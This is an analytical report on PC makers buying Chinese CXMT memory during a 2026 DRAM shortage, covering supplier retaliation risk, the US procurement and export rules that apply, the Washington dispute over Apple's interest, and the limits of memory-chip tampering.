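The closest thing to an open grudge is between Micron and Apple. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said in June that during the last slump Micron had told "a couple of the customers" who were pushing hard on price that "this is not constructive". MacRumors took this as a hint at Apple in *Micron Suggests Apple Helped Cause Memory Price Crisis* (2026). In *Micron CEO Sanjay Mehrotra's Bad Blood With Apple Traces Back Years*, Zafar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that Mehrotra avoided meeting Apple's representatives when he was at the storage company SanDisk.

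That quarrel began over prices, long before Apple showed interest in CXMT, and neither account describes Micron cutting Apple's supply. But it gives PC makers a reason to be careful. If Micron still resents how a customer bargained in 2023, it may also hold purchases from CXMT against PC makers in the next shortage.

PC makers have also seen a dominant supplier do this before, with processors. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Intel had paid Dell large sums not to use chips from its rival AMD, and had cut the payments after Dell announced in 2006 that it would start using AMD chips. The case concerned Dell's accounts, and Dell settled it without admitting the allegations. In 2023 the European Commission fined Intel €376 million for paying HP, Acer and Lenovo to halt or delay products with AMD processors, though a court later reduced the fine.

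Intel's case is only partly comparable to memory. Intel sold most of the world's PC processors, while Samsung has 38 percent of DRAM revenue and two large rivals. Samsung's smaller share may also give it more legal freedom to punish a customer on its own, because European rules on abuse of dominance apply only to dominant companies, and regulators seldom find dominance below a 40 percent share. An agreement among the three memory makers to punish a customer would be illegal whatever their shares.

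### When the purchase is worth the risk

Suppose a PC maker needs 100 units of memory, gets 85 from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and can buy 3 more from CXMT. If the purchase offends the three larger suppliers and they cut its supply by 10 percent, it loses 8.5 units. Buying from CXMT therefore raises the PC maker's expected supply only if the chance of that cut is below about 35 percent (3 ÷ 8.5).

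The threshold depends heavily on who retaliates and for how long. These figures are illustrative, and each row changes something in the first.

| Situation | Units gained | Units lost if penalised | Purchase pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cut supply by 10% for one quarter | 3 | 8.5 | 35% |
| All three cut supply by 20% | 3 | 17 | 18% |
| The 10% cut lasts four quarters, but CXMT delivers for only one | 3 | 34 | 9% |
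| Only one supplier, which provides a third of the 85 units, cuts by 10% | 3 | 2.8 | Pays even if the cut is certain |
| Supply loosens: the maker gets 97 units and can replace four-fifths of any loss | 3 | 1.9 | Pays even if the cut is certain |

A buyer that can't book CXMT's memory beyond the current quarter is close to the case in the third row. It would risk a year of smaller allocations to get three months of extra chips, and even a one-in-ten chance of those cuts would be too high.

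In the fourth row, by contrast, a modest cut by one supplier alone would not outweigh even this small purchase. The executive's fear therefore makes most sense if the penalty would be large or long, or if the other two suppliers would follow. They could do so without any agreement, because each dislikes CXMT for the same reason.

The example also leaves out the executive's suggestion, in the words "too much", that the penalty depends on how much a PC maker buys. If the penalty were the same for any purchase, a PC maker would do best to buy either nothing or as much as it could get. Buying a little makes sense if the big three overlook small orders and react to large ones.

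When supply loosens, offending one of the big three is less risky because a PC maker can replace the lost memory from another supplier. CXMT's extra chips are also less valuable, because a PC maker that can get all the memory it needs from the big three has no reason to buy from CXMT unless CXMT is cheaper or the purchase helps it bargain.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron rarely have both the power to punish a PC maker for buying from CXMT and a reason to do so. In a shortage, a supplier can cut off a PC maker without losing sales because other buyers will take the chips, but CXMT isn't taking sales from it. In a glut, CXMT does take sales, but a supplier that cuts off a PC maker loses even more sales to its rivals.

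### What each of the three stands to lose

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron currently lose almost nothing when PC makers buy from CXMT. Even if HP, Asus and Acer had put CXMT's memory in 300,000 notebooks, the chips would have been worth about $73 million, a thousandth of Samsung's third-quarter DRAM revenue. The three suppliers sold the chips that would have gone into those notebooks to other customers anyway.

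Micron's results suggest how well the three memory makers are doing. In the quarter that ended on 3 September, its revenue was $54.2 billion and its adjusted gross margin was 87 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026). Its net profit for the full fiscal year was $85 billion, about ten times that of the year before, according to 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조* (2026). Its phone and PC memory still had a higher gross margin than its cloud memory, 90 percent against 83, according to 鲍, so Micron would gain little by selling a PC maker's chips to a cloud company instead.

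Bao also reports that Micron's long-term contract liabilities to customers jumped from $568 million to $12.9 billion in one quarter. Such liabilities are generally money a company has received for goods it has not yet delivered. Customers that have paid in advance are unlikely to leave for CXMT, whatever it offers.

Sadana told investors in June that CXMT and YMTC had grown in capability and market share, but that the "overwhelming majority" of their output stayed in China (Liu, *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge*, 2026). This is consistent with CXMT's accounts, which show that 3 percent of its 2025 revenue came from outside China and Hong Kong (The Wire China, *Amid a global memory chip supply crunch, is China the answer*, 2026). The figure may understate CXMT's reach, since a contract manufacturer in China that buys its chips for an Acer notebook could count as a Chinese customer.

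Investors are less relaxed than Sadana. On 12 October, Micron's and SK Hynix's shares each fell by more than 4 percent after CXMT announced progress on a denser memory cell, according to *Micron Stock Dips 4% On Chinese Competitor's Breakthrough* (2026). The cell, known as 4F², would take up about a third less area than the usual design at the same feature size. CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said a server memory product based on it would follow before the end of the year. The drop was small for Micron, whose shares were still up 245 percent since January.

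Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could lose more to CXMT once supply catches up with demand. PC makers buy roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM. If CXMT permanently won a third of that business, that would be about 3 percent of the market, worth $6 billion to $7 billion a quarter at summer 2026 prices. The same chips would bring in far less in a glut, but the big three would have no other buyers for them.

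Samsung has the most revenue to lose to CXMT because it sells the most DRAM. SK Hynix is probably the least exposed to a rival in notebook memory because it has moved furthest into HBM. Both also have plants in China, which they are upgrading to make more advanced chips for AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories*. That gives them a reason to avoid campaigning openly against CXMT's customers, since the Chinese government could interfere with those plants.

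### Micron's position in China

Micron has less business left to protect in China. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong then accounted for about a quarter of Micron's revenue, and Micron estimated that half of those sales were at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, where its business had never recovered. It kept selling to Chinese phone and car makers.

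The restrictions did Micron little harm in 2026, because it could sell its entire output elsewhere. In the longer term they hurt it more, because they forced Chinese cloud companies to find other suppliers, and the largest of those companies now buy from CXMT. Micron therefore faces a competitor with a protected home market where Micron can hardly compete.

As the only large US memory maker, Micron also has political influence in Washington that Samsung and SK Hynix lack. It has pressed the Trump administration to stop Apple from buying Chinese memory, even for products sold abroad, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple and Micron clash before Trump over Chinese memory chips*. HP, also an American company, could face the same opposition if it bought from CXMT on a large scale. Micron's lobbying is the only documented case of one of the three big memory makers acting against a customer's plan to use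 CXMT, and Micron appealed to the government rather than reducing the customer's memory allocation.

### Whether a fourth supplier ends an oligopoly

TechRadar argues that oligopolies usually break when customers become willing to approve an alternative, rather than when a competitor offers a better product. The history of DRAM supports part of this argument.

In the late 1970s, HP bought DRAM from Japanese companies when its American suppliers couldn't deliver enough. In 1980 Richard Anderson, an HP manager, told a conference in Washington that the Japanese chips failed far less often than the American ones. By the middle of the decade, Japanese companies sold most of the world's DRAM, and Intel, a DRAM pioneer, had stopped making it. Customers had first tried the Japanese suppliers because of a shortage, but they stayed because the chips were better.

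Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron. It lost money for years but kept building plants through the slumps with backing from the rest of the Samsung group, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker. Taiwan's ProMOS and Powerchip also licensed their technology and found customers, but both ran up huge losses after prices collapsed in 2007 and gave up the mainstream DRAM business. Qimonda went bankrupt after years as an approved supplier to the major PC makers.

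Customer approval was therefore necessary but far from enough. The entrants that lasted also had competitive costs or an owner willing to pay for years of losses. CXMT has such an owner, but its costs are not yet competitive. US export restrictions have already stopped one Chinese entrant, Fujian Jinhua, which lost access to American equipment in 2018 before it could sell DRAM in volume. A US court acquitted it of stealing Micron's trade secrets in 2024, but by then its plans had already failed.

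The industry's price-fixing cases are a bigger problem for TechRadar's argument. Between 1999 and 2002, DRAM makers fixed the prices they charged large computer companies. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States and paid $300 million. Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Micron also took part but escaped prosecution by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of €331 million and gave Micron immunity for reporting the cartel.

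HP was one of the victims of the price fixing, along with Dell, Apple and others. These companies had more DRAM suppliers than any PC maker has today, and they still paid prices the suppliers had fixed. Approving a fourth supplier does not guarantee competition, because it could choose to match the other three's prices.

No court has found that the big three have fixed prices since then. American buyers sued them in 2018 for allegedly holding back supply together, but a judge dismissed the case and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The judges reasoned that three companies watching the same market could have made the same decisions independently. Lawfully limiting supply in this way is easier with three companies than with four, particularly if the fourth has state owners who care more about growth than profit. CXMT is more likely to disrupt the oligopoly by building plants through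 the next slump than by becoming an approved HP supplier.

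## Which US rules apply to a notebook with CXMT memory

No US rule in force in early December 2026 appears to stop HP, Asus or Acer from selling notebooks with CXMT memory to private buyers, even in the United States. If the three companies kept those models out of the country, as Nikkei's sources said, they went further than the law required. The rules that affect CXMT mostly limit what the US government buys and what American companies send to China. The most important one for a notebook maker is Section 5949, which is due to stop federal agencies from buying machines with CXMT chips starting 23 December 2027.

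### The 1260H list

The list is named after Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. Congress passes a defence act like this every year, and several of the rules below come from these acts. The Pentagon must publish the list annually through 2030, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

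*Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, sets out the criteria for listing a company. The company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also either have ties of ownership, control or affiliation to China's military or certain other state bodies, or contribute to the Chinese defence industry through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian and military technology.

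The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, bringing the total to 134, according to Tom's Hardware's *US DoD adds CXMT, CATL, Tencent to list of companies*. At first a listing only damaged a company's reputation. Congress has since added purchasing limits, mainly in Section 805 of the defence act for fiscal 2024. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or a company it controls. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy goods containing a listed company's products from other suppliers.

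Section 805 doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying an HP notebook with a CXMT chip. WilmerHale notes that the 2027 limit has an exception for finished products and components that contain a listed company's parts, and a memory chip inside a notebook is such a part. The exception would probably not cover a loose memory module sold under CXMT's own name.

The list could still affect HP through its lobbyists. The Pentagon cannot give contracts to a company whose lobbying firm also lobbies for a listed company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises anyone connected to Pentagon contracts to check both supply chains and business relationships.

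Investors in CXMT face a separate risk. The defence act for fiscal 2026 gives the president two years to report on whether any listed company should go on a Treasury list that would prohibit Americans from trading its shares. The trading ban would not stop anyone from buying the company's chips.

The Pentagon dropped CXMT from a February 2026 version of the list but withdrew that version the same day. The January 2025 list apparently remained in force, so CXMT was probably never legally removed. The Pentagon's next update, issued on 8 June, differed from the withdrawn version mainly in that it included CXMT and YMTC.

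### CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon

CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026 in the federal district court in Washington to overturn the listing. The defendants include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two other senior officials, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

CXMT argues in part that the Pentagon's decision to relist it in June was arbitrary and violated its right to due process. According to Pan and Dey's summary of the complaint for Reuters, the company spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information to get off the list. CXMT says the Pentagon then announced its removal, withdrew the announcement and relisted it without adequately explaining the change.

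CXMT also denies any affiliation with the Chinese military and says it makes its chips for civilian and commercial use, according to The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*. It points out that its chips follow JEDEC's civilian standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. The point about standards is not very strong, because a standard DDR5 chip works just as well in a military computer.

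The Pentagon has already used a similar argument against YMTC, which filed its own suit in December 2025. According to Law360's docket page for *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*, YMTC told the judge in April that it designed its products solely for civilian uses, and the Pentagon answered in May that it had "substantial" evidence for the label because the products had military applications.

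CXMT may do better by attacking the evidence about its ties to the state. Notebookcheck describes the Pentagon's case so far as a single sentence, and CXMT says that case relies only on alleged government affiliations. State funds own a large share of the company, but that alone doesn't prove a military connection. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said the lawsuit would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough (*CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon*, 2026, reposted from the South China Morning Post).

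Earlier cases give CXMT limited hope of getting off the Pentagon's list. The phone maker Xiaomi came off a Pentagon list in 2021 after suing, and the chip-equipment maker AMEC did so in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Maker YMTC Sues US Defense Department Over Military Designation* (2025). But Xiaomi sued over a listing under an older law, and the Pentagon removed AMEC before any judge ruled.

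WilmerHale wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon had so far successfully defended its use of Section 1260H, because courts generally defer to federal agencies in such cases. Shi was more optimistic in August, citing recent rulings involving the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotech firm WuXi AppTec as signs that judges would examine the government's evidence and grant interim relief. This relief only suspends some effects of a listing while the case continues, so his examples don't show that CXMT is likely to win.

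The Pentagon declined to comment on the suit, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December. If CXMT won, the Section 805 limits would no longer apply to it, and buying from it would look less awkward. Section 5949 would still apply, because Congress named the company in the law itself.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List limits the goods, software and technical information that companies may send to a listed firm. It does not in itself prohibit buying from one.

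CXMT was not on the Entity List as of 15 August 2026, while YMTC has been on it since 2022. Stanciuc (2026) wrote that day, in *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*, that Apple could legally buy off-the-shelf memory from both companies. According to AppleMagazine, Reuters reported in June that the United States was holding off on adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. Some outlets say CXMT is already on the Entity List, probably because they confuse that list with the Pentagon's, which includes both memory makers.

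CXMT was probably still not on the Entity List in early December, although the last firm confirmation is Stanciuc's from August. The Commerce Department announces additions in the Federal Register, and adding CXMT would have been major news because it had become China's most valuable listed company in August, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*.

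If the department did add CXMT, HP could still buy its chips. Any harm to notebook makers would be indirect, because CXMT would need licences for more of the American equipment, spare parts and software that its plants use, and might produce less memory as a result. Lawmakers who asked the department in July to list CXMT also asked it to bar purchases from listed companies, according to Tom's Hardware, which suggests that a listing alone would not bar them.

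### Export licences for technical information

According to Stanciuc, an American company needs a licence to share product information with CXMT or YMTC. The requirement applies to YMTC because it is on the Entity List. For CXMT, the most likely basis is section 744.23, which the Commerce Department added to the Export Administration Regulations in October 2022.

Section 744.23 covers Chinese plants that make advanced chips. A company must get a licence before sending equipment, materials or technical information that it knows such a plant will use to develop or produce chips. For DRAM, "advanced" originally meant a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The department later switched to a definition based mainly on the size and density of the memory cells. CXMT's G5 process, at just under 12 nanometres, is far below the original 18-nanometre limit.

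If HP wanted a custom memory chip, it would have to tell CXMT what to build, and those instructions could require a licence. A standard chip avoids this problem because HP can read CXMT's data sheet and order by part number without supplying any design information. JEDEC has published what a DDR5 chip must do, and published information falls outside the regulations. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, told the Wall Street Journal that even for the iPhone "there isn't a lot of customization" in memory.

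The rule could still apply during qualification. If a chip fails a test, HP's engineers might want to help CXMT find the cause by sending it measurements from the motherboard or part of the board's circuit design. HP might need a licence if CXMT would use that information to change its chips. Telling CXMT only which published specification the chip had missed would be safer, but the fault would then take longer to find.

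Asus and Acer have more freedom than HP under US export rules because they are Taiwanese. The rules apply to American technology wherever it is, but they probably don't cover a motherboard design developed in Taiwan unless it contains enough controlled American technology.

### Section 5949

Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 applies to a product's components much more broadly than Section 805. It names three Chinese companies (CXMT, YMTC and the contract chipmaker SMIC) and also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The defence and commerce secretaries can add other companies connected to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products that contain these companies' chips. A single CXMT memory chip disqualifies a notebook, and there is no general exception for components.

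The FAR Council, which writes the purchasing rules for federal agencies, set out the details in a proposed regulation, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). It published the proposal on 17 February and took comments until 20 April. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

The final version matters for notebooks because Section 5949 doesn't say whether it covers ordinary commercial products. The council says it won't cover them unless officials determine in writing that it should. Officials intend to do so for both commercial products in general and off-the-shelf goods, which would include notebooks. Until then, the ban on ordinary notebooks is firmly planned but not settled.

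As proposed, the ban would have no minimum purchase size, so it would apply to an office that buys one notebook with a government payment card. It would also depend on the buyer rather than the place of sale, so it would cover a US embassy that bought an HP notebook from a shop in Berlin in 2028, even though HP had made that model for Europe.

HP would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products before offering them to an agency, then certify that none came from the named companies. It could rely on its suppliers' certificates unless it had reason to doubt them, and would not need an outside audit. If it later found or suspected CXMT memory in a machine sold to the government, it would have to report it within 72 hours. The council chose that deadline, though the law allows up to 60 days.

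This makes mix-ups more expensive for HP than for a company with no federal customers. If a technician found CXMT memory in one government machine, HP would have to find out how many others had it. The FAR Council expects the rule to cost companies and the government $530 million in its first year and about $1.86 billion over ten years.

There are several exceptions. Agencies can keep equipment they already have and continue to repair it with CXMT parts. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028, but a notebook would be unlikely to qualify if similar models with Samsung memory were on sale.

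An agency head can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available when needed at an acceptable price. The agency must first consult the Commerce Department and must establish with defence or intelligence officials that the waiver would not harm critical national security interests. The heads of several departments can grant wider waivers on security grounds. A severe memory shortage in 2028 could make the price condition easier to meet, although the council describes waivers as a temporary bridge to compliance.

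Section 5949 doesn't require HP to stop using CXMT memory altogether. A 2018 law, Section 889, bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecoms equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. When Congress passed Section 5949, it was unclear whether contractors would face a similar limit on their own use of Chinese chips, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. The proposed rule contains no such limit. Mondaq's *US Government Procurement Semiconductor Prohibition Regulation Open for Comments* also says that the new ban has two parts but differs from Section 889's.

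One part covers electronic products that contain the chips. The other covers products that use other electronics containing the chips, if those products are for critical systems, mainly national security systems. HP could therefore sell notebooks with CXMT memory in Germany and notebooks with Samsung memory to the US Army, as long as it kept them apart.

HP has to plan for the ban well before it starts, because a business notebook launched in early 2027 could easily still be on sale at the end of that year. If HP approved CXMT's memory for the American version, the company would have to stop using it during the model's life or stop offering that version to agencies. Asus and Acer face the same choice for any models that their resellers offer to the US government.

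The proposed rule would also require contractors classed as "semiconductor covered entities" to tell private customers when a product contains the banned chips. If HP fell into that class, it would have to disclose CXMT memory to non-government buyers too.

### Tariffs

US tariffs apply only to goods entering the country, so they don't affect a notebook that HP ships from a Chinese factory to Germany. The US appears to have no duty specifically on CXMT's memory.

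A 50 percent tariff on semiconductors from China took effect in January 2025 under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative ended a separate investigation of China's older types of chips and set an extra duty of zero percent, which is due to rise in June 2027.

These duties apply to chips imported on their own. Customs officers treat a finished notebook as a computer, and its country of origin normally depends on where it was assembled. The chip tariff would therefore not ordinarily apply to CXMT memory in a notebook built in Vietnam.

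The president could change that under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Rhodium Group's 2024 analysis *Thin Ice* described Section 232 as one of the strongest tools against Chinese chips. A duty based on the chips inside finished electronics would apply to notebooks, but only those imported into the United States. Tariffs changed so often in 2025 and 2026 that an importer would need to check the rate on the day of entry.

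### Bills before Congress

Several bills from 2026 would tighten export controls on China. The MATCH Act, introduced on 2 April, would further restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match the US limits, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). The bill could slow CXMT's expansion and leave less memory for foreign buyers, but it would not ban buying CXMT's chips.

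In July, senators were preparing to attach the MATCH Act to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, along with two bills on China's access to AI chips, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, a news report reproduced by Senator Jim Banks). A House committee amendment would extend the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies until 2035 (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 CHM En Bloc 1*).

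The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The House Rules Committee's later text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the bill would tighten limits on chip exports to China.

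A ban on buying from companies on the 1260H list would change the answers below, as would an amendment extending Section 5949 to contractors' own use of the chips. Export limits would not change them.

### Who may buy what

The table assumes that the notebook contains standard CXMT memory and that the overseas buyer is not a US agency.

| Rule | Sold abroad | Sold to a US consumer | Sold to a US agency |
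|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list and Section 805 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, even to the Pentagon, under the exception for components |
| Entity List | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Export licence rules | Allowed; sharing design information may need a licence | Same | Same |
| Section 5949 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until 22 December 2027; then banned under the proposed rule, barring an exception or waiver |
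| Tariffs | No US duty | Allowed; any duty depends mainly on where the notebook was assembled | Same |

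## The argument over whether US companies should buy Chinese memory

The argument in Washington over Chinese memory has been mostly about Apple, which lobbied the government before committing to any purchase. According to Nikkei, HP was already using CXMT's chips in August, but the company has attracted far less attention.

### Apple's request and the reaction to it

Apple's lobbying became public in late June. *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on six people familiar with the discussions, that Apple had first approached the Commerce Department more than a month earlier. Apple wanted an assurance that the department would not put CXMT on the Entity List. A listing could have cut CXMT off from American equipment halfway through a supply contract, though it would not have stopped Apple from buying the chips.

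Apple faced a similar choice in 2022, when it considered YMTC's flash memory for iPhones and then dropped the idea. Akhter writes that Apple did so after YMTC was added to the Entity List. Seven senators who wrote to Apple this July attributed the decision to pressure from Congress, which fits the dates better because Nikkei reported Apple's retreat in October 2022, two months before the listing in December.

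On 8 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China, according to Constantin's *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (2026). In August the Wall Street Journal reported tests in iPhones and MacBooks. Export rules are an obstacle to custom chips, so Apple would have to use standard parts. MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) reports that Apple usually has memory configured for its own processors and so might have to rework some hardware. Apple's chief operating officer has played this down.

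The first formal objection came on 14 July from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat from California. The committee's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) lists their requests to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick: a quick review to add CXMT to the Entity List, a prohibition on certain American purchases, and joint action with allies. Its headline refers to a "Chinese Memory Chips Ban", although no such ban existed. The proposed prohibition would cover memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary consumer notebooks sold in the US or abroad.

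On 22 July Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the same panel, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), asked Lutnick whether the department planned to let companies buy from CXMT. Khanna suggested that the administration had worsened the shortage by holding up subsidies promised to SK Hynix and Samsung for American plants. But by his own description, the SK Hynix plant would make HBM and the Samsung plant would make processors, so neither would have produced memory for notebooks.

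The seven senators wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on 29 July. Four are Republicans and three are Democrats, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*. Four of the seven represent Idaho, New York or Indiana, where Micron or SK Hynix is building plants, and the letter mentions the workers there. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schumer (2026), the senators asked Apple to promise not to use memory from CXMT or YMTC in any product, in any country. They also asked how far the tests had gone, what technical information Apple had shared, and whether it had asked American or allied memory makers for more supply. They wanted answers by 21 August.

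Cook told investors the next day that Apple faced "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing", according to an article that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reposted. He also said Apple was looking at all options for DRAM but did not name CXMT, 박 (2026) reported in *美 의회 "쓰지마" 압박에도…애플은 中 CXMT D램 테스트 돌입*.

Lutnick gave the administration's position in the Wall Street Journal on 14 August, the day after he attended the opening of an Apple manufacturing centre in Houston. "The Trump administration is not in favor of that," he said of Apple buying Chinese memory. When the reporters asked whether Apple had heard this directly, he answered "Plainly," according to Stanciuc. He did not announce a rule to back up the position.

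Apple appears not to have publicly answered the senators by their deadline or by early December, though it may have replied privately. On 24 August Micron's shares fell on a report that President Trump would let Apple put Chinese memory in products for the Chinese market after Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. Evans (2026) notes in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* that the report relied heavily on a single social media post. No official confirmation appears to have followed.

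John Ternus, who succeeded Cook on 1 September, told Time that Apple was exploring every possible way to secure components (Kitson, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a “serious crisis”*). By early November he was warning of further price rises (*Apple's CEO John Ternus warns RAM cost increases are now 'unprecedented'*, 2026). Neither remark commits Apple to using or avoiding CXMT memory. Apple may have had little choice by then, since CXMT was reportedly turning away foreign customers.

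Pressure from Congress continued on 12 November, when Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026).

### HP, Asus and Acer in the dispute

None of these letters went to HP, Asus or Acer, and no official or lawmaker appears to have commented publicly on Nikkei's August report about them. Moolenaar and Whitesides came closest, noting in one sentence that Dell and HP had reportedly begun qualifying Chinese memory. Khanna links to the February report about HP, Dell, Acer and Asus in a footnote but doesn't name the companies in the text of his letter.

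Lutnick objected to "great American companies using Chinese memory", a description that fits HP as well as Apple. It doesn't fit Asus or Acer.

Apple drew more attention partly because it had made a request to the government, which HP is not known to have done. The senators also reasoned that other buyers would take Apple's approval as a signal to follow. But if Nikkei is right, three PC makers had already approved CXMT's DRAM before the senators sent their letter.

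### Arguments for restricting purchases

Williams (2026) writes in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a CSIS analysis published on 19 November, that American companies that need conventional DRAM must weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations. CXMT's critics worry mostly about the longer term.

Moolenaar and Whitesides argue that every purchase by an American company would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. The word "directly" is hard to defend at present, because CXMT could sell the same chips to someone else at much the same price. The sums are also small, since even the memory in 300,000 notebooks would bring in only about 0.4 percent of CXMT's third-quarter revenue. An American order adds to CXMT's income only if it leads the company to sell more chips or get a higher price for them. It would do so in a glut, so Moolenaar and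 Whitesides's argument gets stronger as the shortage ends. Their argument also assumes that the military ties are real, which CXMT disputes in court.

Akhter is most concerned about the next slump. In 1995 ten companies held about 80 percent of the DRAM market, and several of them, including Hitachi, IBM, NEC and Texas Instruments, have since left it. Public money didn't save Qimonda or Elpida, but Akhter expects CXMT's state owners to let it sell below cost when prices next collapse. Micron has to satisfy private investors while spending about $200 billion on American plants. If Micron could not keep up, the United States would have to rescue it repeatedly or depend on China for memory. Akhter is a lawyer at Microsoft, which buys a lot of memory, but writes in a personal capacity and argues against the company's short-term interest in cheaper chips.

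The best reply, from the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, is that dependence is unlikely because export controls keep CXMT's technology behind. The piece also predicts that the big three will keep making ordinary DRAM regardless, since they use it to improve the yield of each new process before making HBM on it. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, likewise expects most global companies to use CXMT only as a secondary source, according to the article that the Office of Senator Banks reposted.

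This is a better answer to the fear of dependence than to the fear of a price war. A company with higher costs can still sell below its rivals' costs if its owners accept the losses, as CXMT's did in 2023. But stopping HP from buying CXMT's memory wouldn't prevent a price war, because CXMT will have the same plants in the next glut whether or not HP has approved its chips.

HP's approval would make it easier for CXMT's surplus to reach notebooks outside China. ChinaTalk concedes that this is the critics' most defensible point, since a company that has gone to the trouble of qualifying CXMT may want to keep using its memory after the shortage. The effect would fade if HP stopped testing CXMT's newer chips.

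Critics also expect money and experience from ordinary DRAM to help CXMT make HBM for Chinese AI processors. Apple's engineers, for example, would help CXMT make chips that are more consistent and cope better with heat than the industry standard requires, and CXMT could apply the lessons to HBM. ChinaTalk takes this concern seriously but thinks the effect would be small, because Chinese phone, PC and cloud companies already push CXMT to exceed the standard. CXMT would probably learn less from HP than from Apple, because PC makers mostly design their machines around standard memory.

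ChinaTalk suggests that foreign sales could slow CXMT's HBM programme. It estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM only when the yield of the vertical connections reaches about 60 percent, and that CXMT may not pass 40 percent before the end of 2026. With enough foreign orders, CXMT might devote 15 percent of its capacity to HBM instead of 20 percent.

That seems unlikely. CXMT already has more orders for ordinary DRAM than it can fill, so another customer would hardly change its plans, and the Chinese government wants HBM for reasons other than profit. The 20 percent also looks high, since SemiAnalysis forecasts that less than 9 percent of CXMT's wafers will go to HBM at the end of 2026.

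### Tampering

The senators asked Apple what data CXMT's memory could collect. A DRAM chip is poorly suited to collecting data because it runs no software, has no internet connection, and stores and returns bits only when the processor sends a command. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2023) about China's restrictions on Micron concluded that memory is passive and gives attackers no way in.

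Memory chips can still pose a security risk, because passwords and encryption keys pass through them and changing a few bits can be enough to take over the machine. Google researchers showed this in 2015 with a flaw called Rowhammer, in which a program that reads one row of DRAM cells fast enough can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. They used these flips to give an ordinary program full control of a notebook. Rowhammer was an accidental weakness in chips from established makers, but a hostile manufacturer could in theory build a circuit that flips chosen bits when the chip receives a secret pattern of data.

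An attacker would find it difficult to make such a circuit useful. On a typical notebook module, each chip handles only eight of every 64 bits. Many processors also scramble data before storing it, so the pattern meant to trigger the circuit might never reach the chip. The chip couldn't send anything out of the computer by itself, so the attacker would also need a program running on the machine, and someone who has managed that usually has simpler ways to steal data.

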